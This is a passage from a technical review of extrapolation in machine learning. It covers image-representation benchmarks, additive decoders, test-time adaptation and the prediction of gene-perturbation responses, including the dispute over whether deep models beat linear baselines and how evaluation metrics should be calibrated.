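In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested whether networks could report the factors behind an image, such as an object's size, colour and position. They trained more than 2,000 models with 17 approaches on four data sets, including real photographs of objects on a robotic arm. For the extrapolation test, they left out of training every image in which any factor was above a threshold.

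Accuracy dropped sharply for all approaches, including networks pretrained on large image collections. When only one factor was outside its training range, the models usually still predicted the others correctly. For the unfamiliar factor, their predictions were mostly closer to the training average than the true value was. Kang and colleagues likewise found that networks' outputs move towards a constant on unfamiliar inputs. On three of the data sets, predictions for held-out values tended to fall as the true values rose.

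The failure to extrapolate appears to come from the encoders. When Schott and colleagues replaced an encoder with one that returned the true factors, up to their order and signs, a network trained to predict the factors from that encoder's output had an R² of at least 0.99 on the held-out images. Methods designed to separate the factors did not extrapolate better than ordinary supervised networks.

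Montero and colleagues had run related tests in 2021 on two of the same data sets. Their study measured how well unsupervised models reconstructed images with unfamiliar factors, so Schott and colleagues describe it as a study of decoders. Its results were also poor. Montero and colleagues returned to the failures on new combinations in *Lost in Latent Space* (2022).

These results do not contradict the theorems of Saengkyongam and colleagues. The image benchmarks hold out values of the hidden variables, so that, for example, no training image shows a large object. The theorems concern new values of the action, and they assume that hidden variation already produces some large objects under the actions seen in training. Rep4Ex-CF also never applies its encoder to an image from a new action. To match the theorems, an image benchmark would need an action that shifts the average object size,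 with individual sizes varying widely at every value of the action.

### Did scale change the result?

More recent studies have tested larger networks and networks pretrained on more data. The variety of the training data has mattered more than its amount or the size of the model for generalizing to new combinations of familiar values. Pretraining has not solved extrapolation to new values in the image tests, and the video tests are inconclusive.

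Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 vision models on six data sets. Some models had already been pretrained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The researchers varied how many properties each test image shared with its nearest training example. Accuracy was almost perfect on familiar combinations and usually fell as the overlap shrank. No model succeeded on any data set when the test images had property values that were excluded from training.

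The failure on new values is less informative than it seems, because the models chose from a fixed list of labels. If training never includes a large object, an ordinary classifier learns only that "large" is the wrong answer. Schott and colleagues avoided this problem by using networks that output numbers instead of labels.

Camposampiero and colleagues also designed networks that partly separate the processing of each property. These networks improved accuracy on new combinations by 23% with only 16% more parameters, compared with 600% more for a completely separate network per property.

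In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separated the effect of the amount of data from the effect of its variety. They trained networks to recognise two properties, such as shape and colour, from a limited set of combinations. Adding images of the same combinations did not help the networks with new combinations, but adding more property values and more combinations did.

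With enough variety in the training data, the networks learned to represent an image as the sum of a shape vector and a colour vector. The representation of a blue square then equals that of a red square, minus that of a red circle, plus that of a blue circle. Uselis and colleagues prove that when representations are sums of this kind, two training combinations for each value are enough to recognise all the others.

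Uselis and colleagues also tested large pretrained models, including DINO, which learns from unlabelled images, and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. These models did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect, even though the researchers chose the best settings by looking at the test results. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports better results for CLIP, which did consistently well on real photographs of combinations missing from its pretraining data. Model size made little difference, but frequencies in the pretraining data predicted CLIP's performance.

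Tests of video generators check whether the generated videos obey physical laws, but they do not hold a known range of heights, speeds or masses out of training. The models are trained on huge collections of footage, so a correct video may reflect similar training footage rather than extrapolation beyond it. *Evaluating Newtonian Mechanics in Video Generative Models with Real Physical Systems* (2025) uses "extrapolation" to mean continuing a video into the future. Models did this better from several frames than from one, since a single frame does not show how fast anything is moving.

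Larger models have not been reliably better on this question either. *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear* (2025) compares two objects falling from different heights. Fall time grows with the square root of height, so an object dropped from four times the height should take twice as long to fall, whatever the camera's scale or frame rate. Most models got such ratios wrong. Objects also fell more slowly in videos from two models with 14 billion parameters than in videos from smaller versions with 5 and 2 billion. Fine-tuning on 100 examples partly corrected the errors, including in new scenarios.

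*Principia* (2026) tests models on physical relations, such as how a pendulum's length affects its swing. Larger Qwen and Gemini models scored 0.04 and 0.12 lower, respectively, than smaller ones from the same family. *Apple-π* (2026) found that video models did worse on events that involved several laws in succession than on events that involved one, which resembles the difficulty with new combinations. They also did worse on real scenes than on simulated ones governed by the same laws.

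A model that has learned the law can still produce a wrong video if it starts from the wrong state, for example because it estimated an object's speed incorrectly (*Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, 2026).

### Additive decoders and new combinations

The sums that Uselis and colleagues observed inside networks can also hold for the images themselves. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, study images that are the sum of separate parts:

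x = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂) + …

Here each z is a block of hidden variables, such as one ball's position, and each f draws the corresponding part of the image.

Suppose the training images show two balls at various heights, but never both in the upper half. An image with both balls high must then equal

(ball 1 high, ball 2 low) + (ball 1 low, ball 2 high) − (both low),

where each term is a familiar image and the arithmetic applies to every pixel. The low balls and the background cancel. A decoder that satisfies the equation above and reproduces the training images therefore has no freedom in how it draws the missing combination.

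To use this, the learned representation must also keep the two balls apart. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that it does, without any labels or interventions, if the following conditions hold:

- The true and learned decoders are both additive, smooth and one-to-one, with smooth inverses, and so is the drawing of each part on its own.
- The autoencoder reconstructs the training images perfectly.
- The true decoder is sufficiently nonlinear. For two balls with one height each, the first and second derivatives of the image with respect to the heights must be linearly independent.
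- The training values form one connected region.

The decoder's nonlinearity is necessary because, if the image were a weighted sum of the two heights, an autoencoder could use any two different mixtures of the heights and still be additive. Connectedness matters because, if the training values formed two separate regions, the first learned variable could represent the left ball in one region and the right ball in the other.

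The hidden variables may otherwise depend on each other in almost any way. Lachapelle and colleagues call the result Cartesian-product extrapolation because the decoder is correct for every combination of block values that occur separately in training. The result does not cover images with a ball higher than any in the training images. The theorem guarantees recovery of each block only up to an invertible function, which may be nonlinear, so it does not provide the affine identifiability that a straight-line prediction needs.

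The tests of the theory used images of two coloured balls. In one data set, only the balls' heights varied, and training excluded images with both balls in the upper half. In two others, each ball could move horizontally and vertically. The scores below measure how well the learned variables match the true ones, where 100 is the best score. Each is an average over ten random starts.

| Test images | Additive decoder | Ordinary decoder |
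|---|---|---|
| Heights only, familiar combinations | 91.5 | 70.6 |
| Heights only, both balls high | 89.5 | 73.7 |
| Free movement, independent positions | 92.2 | 53.9 |
| Free movement, dependent positions | 99.9 | 78.1 |

Both decoders reconstructed the training images with very small errors, so a good fit again did not show whether a decoder would extrapolate. Only the additive decoder could generate images with both balls in the upper half. Its score for matching the heights was almost as high on these new combinations as on those seen in training.

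Additivity is a strong restriction for real images. When one ball partly hides another, the image is no longer a sum. Lachapelle and colleagues removed such images from the data sets with free movement. The theorem extends to some non-additive images, such as multiplicative ones, if a known transformation like the logarithm turns them into sums.

### Adapting to an image from outside the support

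In *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, Kong and colleagues consider how to classify an unfamiliar image that is already available. For example, a model that learned to recognise cows from photographs of cows in pastures might be given a photograph of a cow on the moon.

They divide the hidden variables into c, which determines the label, and s, which does not. In the new image, s may lie outside its training range, but c must stay within its own. The model must therefore recognise c despite the change in s. In the hormone trial, by contrast, the variable that leaves its range determines the symptoms, so ignoring it would give the wrong answer.

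Kong and colleagues prove two results, which differ in how much of the image s can change. If it can change every pixel, as a new camera angle does, they assume that c takes a finite number of values, such as the classes cat and dog. The mixing must be smooth and invertible, and s must stay close enough to its training range:

distance of s from its training range ≤ D / (2J).

D is the smallest difference between an image of the correct class and one of any other class at the edge of the training range. J is the largest rate at which an image can change with the hidden variables.

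The bound follows from the same reasoning as the 2Lδ uncertainty for Lipschitz functions. If D is 10 and J is 2, for example, s can move up to 2.5 units outside its range. Images of different classes cannot coincide below this limit. The model must then fit the new image with the smallest possible change in s, and only the correct class allows a change that small.

When s affects only some of the pixels, as a new background does, there is no limit on the distance if two conditions hold. The unaffected pixels must determine c, which they would not if a stain turned a 7 into a 1. They must also depend on each other in a way that lets the model tell them apart from the affected pixels. The cow on the moon meets these conditions if the model can pick out the cow.

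Kong and colleagues first tested the method on simulated data with two classes, classifying one new point in each of 50 runs. When s affected all the features, accuracy was 69% to 78% at four distances from the centre of the training data. When it affected only some, accuracy was 70% to 76%. A model trained only on the original data scored 45% to 59%, little better than guessing.

These results support the method more than the details of the theory. The theorems guarantee correct classification with unlimited data, but about a quarter of the answers were wrong. With 50 runs, each accuracy has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so the test could not show whether performance falls once s passes the limit.

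For photographs, Kong and colleagues started from an existing method that adapts a network to each test image by training it to fill in hidden parts of that image. They added a step that makes the network's classification more confident, as a practical way of moving c towards a familiar class. On ImageNet photographs with 15 types of corruption, such as fog, snow and noise, average accuracy rose from 43.3% to 47.7%. (The published table gives the first average as 45.9%, which does not match its 15 entries.)

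Accuracy improved for 12 types of corruption and fell for defocus, motion and zoom blur. It fell by about 10 percentage points for motion and zoom blur. Blur changes almost every pixel, so the theory guarantees success only when the blur is mild. Greater confidence also does not help if the network already predicts the wrong class.

In another experiment, Kong and colleagues varied the extent and strength of the change separately by adding noise to square regions of small photographs, which they then classified with an older adaptation method. The error hardly changed as the noise grew stronger if the regions were small, but with large regions it rose steeply, and the method failed at high noise levels.

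## Unseen combinations of perturbations and the gene-expression tests

Biologists can check a learned representation through its predictions, because nobody knows the true hidden variables of a living cell that a check like the light-tunnel study's would require. If a method predicts how cells respond to the loss of two genes at once, a laboratory can switch off both genes and compare the cells' response with the prediction.

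Perturb-seq experiments use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to raise or lower the activity of chosen genes, then count the RNA molecules each cell has made from thousands of genes. A hundred genes give 4,950 possible pairs, and laboratories can test only a small share of them.

### Perturbations as shifts of hidden variables

Von Kügelgen and colleagues developed the perturbation distribution autoencoder (PDAE) for this problem. A label a lists how much of each perturbation a cell received. For knockouts the entries are 0 or 1, so (1, 1, 0) means that the first two of three genes are off. The model is

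- Z = Z_base + W·a
- X = f(Z, ε)

Z_base varies from cell to cell, as V does in the hormone model, and each column of W is the shift that one perturbation causes. The target is the distribution of the measurements X, and there is no separate outcome Y for the hidden variables to be confounded with. Measuring a cell destroys it, so nobody can observe the same cell with and without a perturbation. The method therefore predicts populations instead of individual cells.

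Rep4Ex-CF needs actions that cover a continuous range, which knockouts do not. Theorem 4.1 of von Kügelgen and colleagues instead makes a strong assumption about the shape of the hidden variation. Its conditions are:

- There is no noise, so X = f(Z). The function f is one-to-one and twice continuously differentiable, and so is its inverse.
- Z_base has a normal distribution. Its mean and covariance don't matter, because f can absorb them.
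- The analyst knows the number d of hidden variables. Relative to a reference condition, the training perturbations shift these variables in d linearly independent directions.

If two such models produce the same distributions in all training conditions, they have the same hidden variables and training shifts, up to a rotation or reflection. The proof takes the earlier argument that two doses rule out Z³ and extends it to d hidden variables. Fixing the variance leaves only rotations and reflections.

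Theorem 4.7 extends this result to unseen labels. Let a₀ be the reference label. The data determine the distribution for a new label a\* if a\* − a₀ is a weighted sum of the differences a_e − a₀ for the training labels a_e. Data from control cells and the single knockouts (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) therefore determine the distribution for the double knockout (1, 1, 0). If the labels were doses, the same data would also determine the distribution for (3, 0, 0).

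Perturbation effects can add up in the hidden variables without adding up in the measurements. In simulations by von Kügelgen and colleagues, the first hidden variable is the logarithm of a point's distance from the origin and the second is its angle. A control cell with both variables at zero appears at (1, 0). Raising the first variable by 1 moves it to (2.72, 0), and raising the second by 1 moves it to (0.54, 0.84). Adding both movements to the control cell's position gives (2.26, 0.84), but raising both variables by 1 gives (1.47, 2.29).

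The model excludes interactions in the hidden variables. If a pair's shift differed from the sum of the single shifts, Theorem 4.1 would still hold, because it can identify any set of training shifts that is diverse enough. But the single shifts would no longer determine the shift of an untested pair.

### A gene that no experiment has perturbed

In the earlier example with two hidden variables and three genes, the genes shift the variables by (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the training data contain control cells and knockouts of the first two. Theorem 4.1 identifies the hidden variables, but a model in which the third gene shifts them by (−5, 2) fits the training data equally well.

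Prior knowledge can fill the gap if it relates the new gene to familiar ones. Suppose the literature or a pretrained model supplies a vector for each gene:

- Gene 1: (1, 1, 1, 1)
- Gene 2: (1, −1, −1, 1)
- Gene 3: (1.2, 0.8, 0.8, 1.2)

The third vector equals the first plus 0.2 times the second. If shifts are linear in these vectors, gene 3 must shift the hidden variables by (1, 0.2), and Theorem 4.7 determines the distribution.

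Von Kügelgen and colleagues present this as continuing the previous example, but in that example the third gene's true shift was (1, 1). With these vectors, the method would predict the wrong distribution, and no data on the first two genes could reveal the mistake.

### How PDAE learns from unpaired cells

PDAE consists of an encoder, a matrix Ŵ and a decoder that also takes random noise as an input. During training, it encodes cells from one condition, e, adds Ŵ·(a_h − a_e) to the encoding and decodes the result to simulate cells from another condition, h. It compares the simulated cells with real ones from h using the energy loss, as in engression, summed over all pairs of conditions. To predict a new condition, PDAE encodes, shifts and decodes training cells in the same way, with the new condition's label in place of a_h.

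PDAE also has a reconstruction loss, but this loss updates only the decoder. PDAE's encoder is therefore not trained to keep variation merely because it is large, unlike the autoencoder that learned noise instead of the hormone level.

The simulations used two hidden variables with a standard deviation of 0.25 and three perturbations with shifts (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Each method trained on 16,384 observations from each of four conditions, the control and the three single perturbations. The test conditions fell into two groups, those whose average shift lay inside the square whose corners are the training averages and those whose average shift lay outside it.

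| Method | Energy distance, inside | Energy distance, outside | Error in the mean, inside | Error in the mean, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDAE | 0.001 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.090 |
| Linear regression | 0.069 | 0.536 | 0.131 | 0.524 |
| Pooled data from the relevant single perturbations | 0.596 | 1.130 | 0.382 | 0.894 |
| CPA | 0.600 | 1.538 | 0.516 | 1.132 |
| All training data pooled | 0.855 | 1.908 | 0.441 | 1.298 |

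The energy distance is zero when the predicted and true distributions are equal. CPA, the compositional perturbation autoencoder, is an older model that also adds perturbation effects to hidden variables, but it is not trained to match whole distributions. Linear regression predicts the average measurements directly from the label.

PDAE's fit inside the square was almost perfect. Outside it, the energy distance was 18 times as large, although Theorem 4.7 covers those conditions too. The difference comes from the finite sample. For example, the average shift for the label (1, 0, 1) is (2, 1), so half of the test observations have a first hidden variable above 2. We would expect only about one of the 65,536 training observations to lie that far out. Even if the encoder and the matrix are correct, the decoder must still extrapolate. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suspect that the network's implicit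 preference for simple functions helped it here, and that results on other examples would be worse.

### The noise sweep

In another simulation, von Kügelgen and colleagues added eight features that contained only Gaussian noise and raised the noise's standard deviation in steps from 0 to 10. PDAE predicted best when the noise was low. As the noise grew, its advantage over linear regression disappeared, and at the highest levels the methods did little better than pooling all the training data.

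This is an estimation failure, because the two informative features stayed exact throughout and a method that ignored the other eight could have done as well with noise of standard deviation 10 as with no noise. But PDAE's loss depends on distances across all ten features. At that noise level, two observations typically lie about 40 apart because of the noise alone. Moving the informative features by 2 increases that distance only to 40.05, so a wrong shift barely changes the loss.

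Gene data could cause the same difficulty, since most of the thousands of measured genes hardly respond to a given perturbation. But the sweep used a single random seed, so we cannot determine from it precisely how much noise PDAE can tolerate.

### Rewriting a new value as a new combination

PDAE can predict an unseen pair because both of its parts are familiar. Bilinear transduction tries to put values beyond the training range into the same form. Netanyahu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, write a new input as a training input x, called the anchor, plus a difference Δ. The prediction is the product of two learned vectors,

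h(Δ, x) = φ₁(Δ)·φ₂(x).

The model learns from pairs of training points to predict the outcome at one point from the other point and the difference between them. For a new input, it uses as an anchor a training point whose difference from that input is close to a difference seen in training.

In the drug trial, the average score at dose x + Δ is

4(x + Δ)² + 1 = (4x² + 1)·1 + 8x·Δ + 4·Δ².

This is a sum of three products, so vectors of length 3 are enough. To predict at dose 1.5, we can use anchor 1 and difference 0.5. The trial has pairs with anchor 1 and a lower dose, and pairs with difference 0.5, such as 0.2 and 0.7, but no pair with both anchor 1 and difference 0.5. If we know that three products are enough, the observed pairs determine the missing combination, much as the known entries of a low-rank table can determine the missing ones. This gives the correct answer, 10.

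The method can extrapolate only as far as dose 2. It cannot reach dose 3 because dose 3 is at least 2 away from every dose in the trial, and no two trial doses differ by more than 1.

Limiting the number of products is a strong assumption, because the only smooth functions that satisfy it exactly are sums of exponentials multiplied by polynomials, including sines and cosines. Šola and colleagues needed almost the same class for their interaction terms. *Compositional Conservatism* (2024) describes the method, which it applies to reinforcement learning, as a special case of compositional generalisation.

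*Known Unknowns* (2025) adapts bilinear transduction to materials and molecules in order to predict property values higher than any in the training data. For solids, the input is a fixed numerical description of the chemical composition. The model trains on pairs in which the anchor has the lower property value, so it learns to predict increases. Using it to find a material stronger than any known one requires assuming that a change in composition affects strong materials in a way the model can learn from weaker ones.

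### Two-gene predictions on real cells

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested PDAE on two public data sets, each with about 8,200 measured genes.

| | Norman | Wessels |
|---|---|---|
| Cells | 88,600 leukaemia cells | 22,800 monocytes |
| Effect on the chosen genes | Raises their activity | Lowers their activity |
| Perturbations | 236 | 185 |
| Pairs among them | 131 | 158 |

The training data included control cells, all single perturbations, and a quarter of the pairs. Another quarter of the pairs served for validation and the remaining half for testing. A second run tested on the other half, so each pair appeared in the test data once.

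One score was a squared error that gives more weight to genes that respond strongly. The other was a similarly weighted correlation between predicted and true differences from the data set's average. The comparison included the deep-learning methods GEARS and PRESAGE, which use prior biological knowledge, and a third deep-learning method, scLambda. It also included linear regression and an additive baseline, which sums the effects of the two single perturbations. A "technical duplicate", which predicts half of the cells with a given pair of perturbations from the other half, indicated how good a prediction could be.

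On the Norman data, PDAE did better than the three deep-learning methods and the simple baselines, and about as well as linear regression. On the Wessels data, its correlation was similar to or slightly lower than those of PRESAGE and linear regression, and all methods did similarly badly on squared error.

The Norman comparison gives PDAE a slight advantage, because its settings came from a handful of trial runs on that data set, while the other deep methods used their published settings. The Wessels data are a fairer test. The nonlinear encoder and decoder showed no clear advantage over linear regression on either data set.

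Linear regression is also a stronger baseline than the additive baseline that most studies use. Suppose every perturbation triggers the same stress response, which raises some gene's expression by 1 whether the laboratory perturbs one gene or two. The additive baseline counts this response twice and predicts 2 for every pair. If the training data include some pairs, a regression with an intercept can learn to treat the response as part of the intercept and predict about 1. This misfits only the control cells. Von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend that future studies report linear regression because it can use the extra information in the training pairs.

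### Noise or interactions?

Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest that gene data are too noisy for nonlinear methods to show their advantage, which would be consistent with the noise sweep. Noise is a less convincing explanation for why every method, linear or not, did so much worse than the technical duplicate on the Wessels data.

Suppose each condition has 120 cells, roughly the average there, and control cells are plentiful. The duplicate is an average over 60 cells, so its sampling variance is twice that of an average over all 120. The sum of two single effects, each averaged over 120 cells, also has twice the variance. If the effects were additive, the additive baseline should come close to the duplicate. The large gap suggests that pairs interact, or that something else changes when a cell receives two perturbations, such as how well each one works. Cell counts vary between conditions,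 so this is only a rough argument.

Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, measured interactions directly in a version of the Norman data with 100 single perturbations and 124 pairs. Across the 1,000 most active genes for each pair, they found 5,035 interactions, about 4% of the possible 124,000. Most of those they could classify were buffering, meaning the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the individual effects. Synergistic interactions, where the combined effect was larger than the sum, made up 0.6% of all cases.

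Since detectable interactions are rare, the additive baseline is hard to beat on average. All seven deep models in the study had clearly larger errors than the baseline, even though they trained on 62 of the pairs and the baseline used none. Five were foundation models pretrained on data from millions of cells, and the other two were GEARS and CPA. The result held across five random splits.

A model could still be useful if it predicted which combinations depart from additivity. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues therefore checked whether the large departures in each model's predictions matched the real interactions. No model did better than a baseline that always predicts no change. That baseline can predict buffering correctly by accident, because its prediction of zero change is smaller than the sum of two effects in the same direction. The deep models also predicted mostly buffering, and their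 rare predictions of synergy were seldom correct. For most genes, the predictions of three foundation models did not vary between perturbations.

### Which prior knowledge helps with unseen genes?

Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tested predictions for genes that no training experiment had perturbed. Their linear model resembles the example with prior vectors:

Y ≈ G·W·Pᵀ + b.

Y holds the average activity of every measured gene under every perturbation, and b holds each gene's average over all perturbations. G contains a short vector for each measured gene, P contains one for each perturbation, and the fitted matrix W links them. For a new gene, the analyst supplies its vector in P.

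No deep model consistently beat this linear model, or even b alone. When Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues put the vectors learned by GEARS and two foundation models into the linear model, it did at least as well as the original GEARS and the foundation model scGPT. The foundation models' vectors gave better predictions than b alone, so they contained some useful information, but they did not consistently beat vectors computed from the training data.

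Vectors from perturbation data in another cell line did consistently help. A gene's effect in one kind of cell helps predict its effect in another, especially for genes that behave similarly in both. Pretraining on unperturbed cells shows which genes are active together, but not what happens when one of them changes.

Newer studies also suggest that performance depends on the quality of the prior knowledge. *The Delta Gap* (2026) predicts the response to an unseen perturbation from the most similar known ones. The score was 0.211 when GEARS's predictions determined similarity and 0.592 when the true responses did. The known perturbations therefore contain much more useful information than can be found with current representations. A simple linear baseline also outperformed every deep variant in that study. In *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional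 Response Prediction* (2026), a linear model with gene vectors from a language model reached a correlation of 0.515, compared with 0.460 for the best deep model.

How well models predict pairs depends most on whether the single genes appeared in training, as Theorem 4.7 would suggest. In *VCBench* (2026), all nine models scored higher on one correlation measure when the training data covered more of a pair's genes. When the training data covered neither gene, simple reference models were among the best on some measures.

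### When the average response scores well

A common score is the correlation between the predicted and true changes in gene expression relative to control cells. Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025), in *Systema*, found that this correlation can be high for a method that uses no information about the particular gene perturbed. On ten data sets, they compared CPA, GEARS and scGPT with a baseline that always predicts the average perturbed cell. For unseen single-gene perturbations, this baseline had the highest correlation on every data set.

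The reason is that different perturbations often change cells in similar ways. In one data set, 46% of perturbed cells were in the first phase of the cell cycle, compared with 25% of control cells. Researchers also often perturb genes with related functions, which makes the responses more alike.

Viñas Torné and colleagues measured this with the cosine similarity between each perturbation's effect and the average effect, where 1 means that the two have the same direction. The similarity averaged 0.76 on one widely used data set and 0.50 on Norman's. Across the ten data sets, models scored better where the average similarity was higher, with a correlation of 0.95 for GEARS and 0.91 for scGPT.

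Measuring changes from the average perturbed cell removes most of the response that perturbations share. With this reference, all methods scored poorly on unseen single genes, though scGPT was slightly ahead. On Norman's pairs where neither gene had appeared in training, the average perturbed cell beat GEARS by 11% on the original score, but only GEARS and scGPT had non-negative scores with the new reference.

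When both genes had appeared alone in training, GEARS and scGPT did about as well as a baseline that averages the two single responses. If responses are measured from the average perturbed cell, this baseline gets the same correlation as adding them, because the average is half the sum and correlation ignores scale. The new reference removes the inflated scores, but simple addition still does about as well as the deep models on these pairs.

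In their slides for a workshop at EMBL (2025), Ahlmann-Eltze and Huber agree that the shared response inflates the correlation. This affects their main results less, because those results use the distance between predicted and observed activity, which does not depend on a reference.

### The dispute over calibrated metrics

Distances have a different weakness, which is that errors on the many unchanged genes can outweigh errors on the few that change. Suppose a perturbation changes 50 of 8,200 genes by 1 and leaves the rest alone. Predicting no change gives a mean squared error of 0.006. A model that finds all 50 changes but is off by 0.1 on every gene has an error of 0.01, so it looks worse. On the 50 genes alone, the error is 1 for predicting no change and 0.01 for the model. *Needles in the Haystack* identifies this dilution as the main reason average predictions score well.

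*Diversity by Design* (Mejia, Miller and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument from simulations and two real data sets. When few genes respond, or when control cells differ from all perturbed cells, common metrics give high scores to a model that predicts the same average for every perturbation.

Most of the same researchers then revisited the benchmarks in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* (Miller, Mejia and colleagues, 2025), which examined 13 metrics on 14 data sets. They call a metric well calibrated if it clearly separates uninformative predictions from a positive control that uses real data from the perturbation. Plain squared error and the correlation of changes from control often failed this test, while weighted and rank-based metrics passed. On the metrics that passed, deep models beat the average,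 control-cell and linear baselines.

This contradicts Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, who found that no deep model consistently beat the average on unseen single genes. On pairs, the two studies disagree less than their titles suggest, since Miller and colleagues report that deep models beat the additive baseline only in some cases. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues repeated their pair test on the genes that changed most and with the correlation of changes, and got the same overall result. This partly answers *PerturBench*'s (2024) criticism that their study and several others rely on squared error alone.

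The PDAE experiments used the data splits of Miller and colleagues and the kind of weighted metrics they recommend, but linear regression still matched the best deep model on the Norman data. Poor metrics can therefore explain why deep models seemed no better than predicting the average, but not why they fail to beat a good linear baseline on pairs of perturbations.

Weighted metrics also miss some errors. If only the 50 responding genes count, a model that predicts a change of 1 in all 8,200 genes gets a perfect score. *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score* (2025) examines a popular alternative, which measures whether a prediction is closer to the right perturbation than to others. The score depends heavily on the distance measure and on the size of the predicted effects.

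*AmbiModBench* (2026) tests the metrics themselves on 490 perturbations. It mixes the average response with an independent measurement of the true one and records how each score changes as the share of the true response grows. It also shuffles the genes. Some scores that compare distributions of values ignore which gene is which, so shuffling does not affect them. (The energy loss in PDAE does keep track of the genes.)

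A metric can also favour one kind of model because of how it is defined. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) reports that GEARS and the additive baseline have a negative R² on individual cells from unseen pairs. If R² compares a prediction with the average of those same cells, as the study's explanation suggests, any single predicted profile must score zero or less, because no fixed profile has a smaller squared error than the average. The negative values are then weak evidence of how well the two methods predict averages.

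The title of Vollenweider and Bühlmann (2026), *Signal, Bounds, and Baselines*, lists the three things they think an evaluation should address. To assess the signal, they propose diagnostics for the metrics, along with scores based on genes whose activity clearly changes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues took their weighted correlation from this work.

The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* describes the dispute over foundation models as unresolved and recommends choosing metrics to suit the application. A laboratory looking for synergistic gene pairs, for example, gains little from a model that predicts average activity well but misses the synergies.

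Overall averages may also hide where progress is possible. For each perturbation, *Where Simple Baselines Fail* measures how much of the range between a negative and a positive control a simple baseline covers. Across nine data sets, simple baselines nearly solved about 40% of the evaluations, while other evaluations had a reproducible signal that the baselines did not explain. Both kinds of evaluation occurred within the same type of prediction task.

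## Checks that can be run before trusting an extrapolation

Checks on the hormone trial's data can only reveal an assumption that already fails between doses 0 and 1, or show that training went wrong. They cannot show whether the gut stops absorbing the hormone above dose 1.5. Saengkyongam and colleagues likewise say that training data may refute the assumptions of Rep4Ex-CF but cannot verify them. They suggest validating on a held-out range of actions and testing for linear invariance, but report results for neither check.

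### Validation on a held-out range

Ordinary cross-validation holds out patients at random, so each held-out patient's dose is close to some training patient's dose, and the error measures interpolation. Holding out a whole range of doses tests extrapolation instead. Saengkyongam and colleagues suggest that if the error is much larger when a range is held out, a key assumption may be false and transforming the action (here, the dose) might help.

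Suppose the actions run from −1 to 1, M0 is 1, V and U are independent standard normal variables and l(z) = z², so the average outcome is a² + 1. The analyst fits the method on actions between −0.6 and 0.6, then compares predicted and actual average outcomes in bands further out. The table shows the errors in three scenarios for a method that has learned the inner range perfectly.

| Size of the action | Action always shifts the level linearly | Shift stops growing at 0.8 | Shift stops growing at 1.5 |
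|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 0 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 3 (unobserved) | 0 | 8.36 | 6.75 |

With 10,000 observations, each band contains about 1,000, and its average outcome has a standard error of about 0.08. In the second world, a plot of error against distance would therefore show the problem only in the last band. In the third world, the method passes in every band but is still badly wrong at 3.

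Passing would be weak evidence even if we could rule out such a change. At a = 1, half of the levels lie above 1, where the inner range supplies about 1,040 observations. At a\* = 3, half lie above 3, where the full range supplies only about 42. The prediction at a\* = 3 is therefore much harder than the test at a = 1. No split can fix this, because the range is only 2 units wide and cannot contain a test 2 units past the edge of the fitted part.

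A failure is more informative than a pass, since the method has gone wrong at a fifth of the distance the real prediction requires. But shrinking the range can itself cause the failure. The inner range has only 60% of the observations, and bends in the encoder are harder to detect there. For an encoder that returns Z³, the linear invariance penalty is about 21 times smaller on the inner range than on the full range, and detecting the bend takes about 186,000 observations instead of 14,500. A method could fail the rehearsal and do better with all the data.

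The analyst can repeat the exercise with fitted ranges of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and see whether the error at a given distance shrinks. The held-out patients also have blood readings, so they can check separately whether the encoder's average output stays on the fitted line and whether the outcome function still predicts well from that output.

Training and testing a model within each outer band can also show whether outcomes there are predictable at all. *Wavelet-Based Parity Detection Revisited* (2025) tested a classifier on integers larger than those in its training data, and its accuracy fell from 80% on the nearest band of magnitudes to 60% on the furthest. Models trained and tested within a single band scored between 78% and 88%, so the larger numbers were not much harder in themselves.

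Results below and above the training range should be plotted separately, because extrapolation can be harder on one side. *Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework* (2026) trains a model of diffusion on an intermediate time window and compares its predictions with an exact solution at earlier and later times. The earlier times are the harder test because the solution has much finer structure there.

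R² can also make good predictions look poor when the held-out band is narrow. It divides the error by the variance of the held-out outcomes, and a narrow band has little variance to explain. In the band from 0.9 to 1.0 above, the average outcome rises only from 1.81 to 2, so even perfect predictions of that average would have an R² near zero on individual patients. *Skaling* (2026), which predicts how language models improve with size and data, reports R² only for interpolation.

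### Is the held-out group really outside?

A check meant to test extrapolation can test interpolation instead if it holds out the wrong variable. *TabularMath* (2026) sorts mathematical problems by their answer and tests on those with the largest answers. In its set of school-level problems, 96% of the test answers were larger than every training answer, but 82% of the test questions had all their main inputs within the training range.

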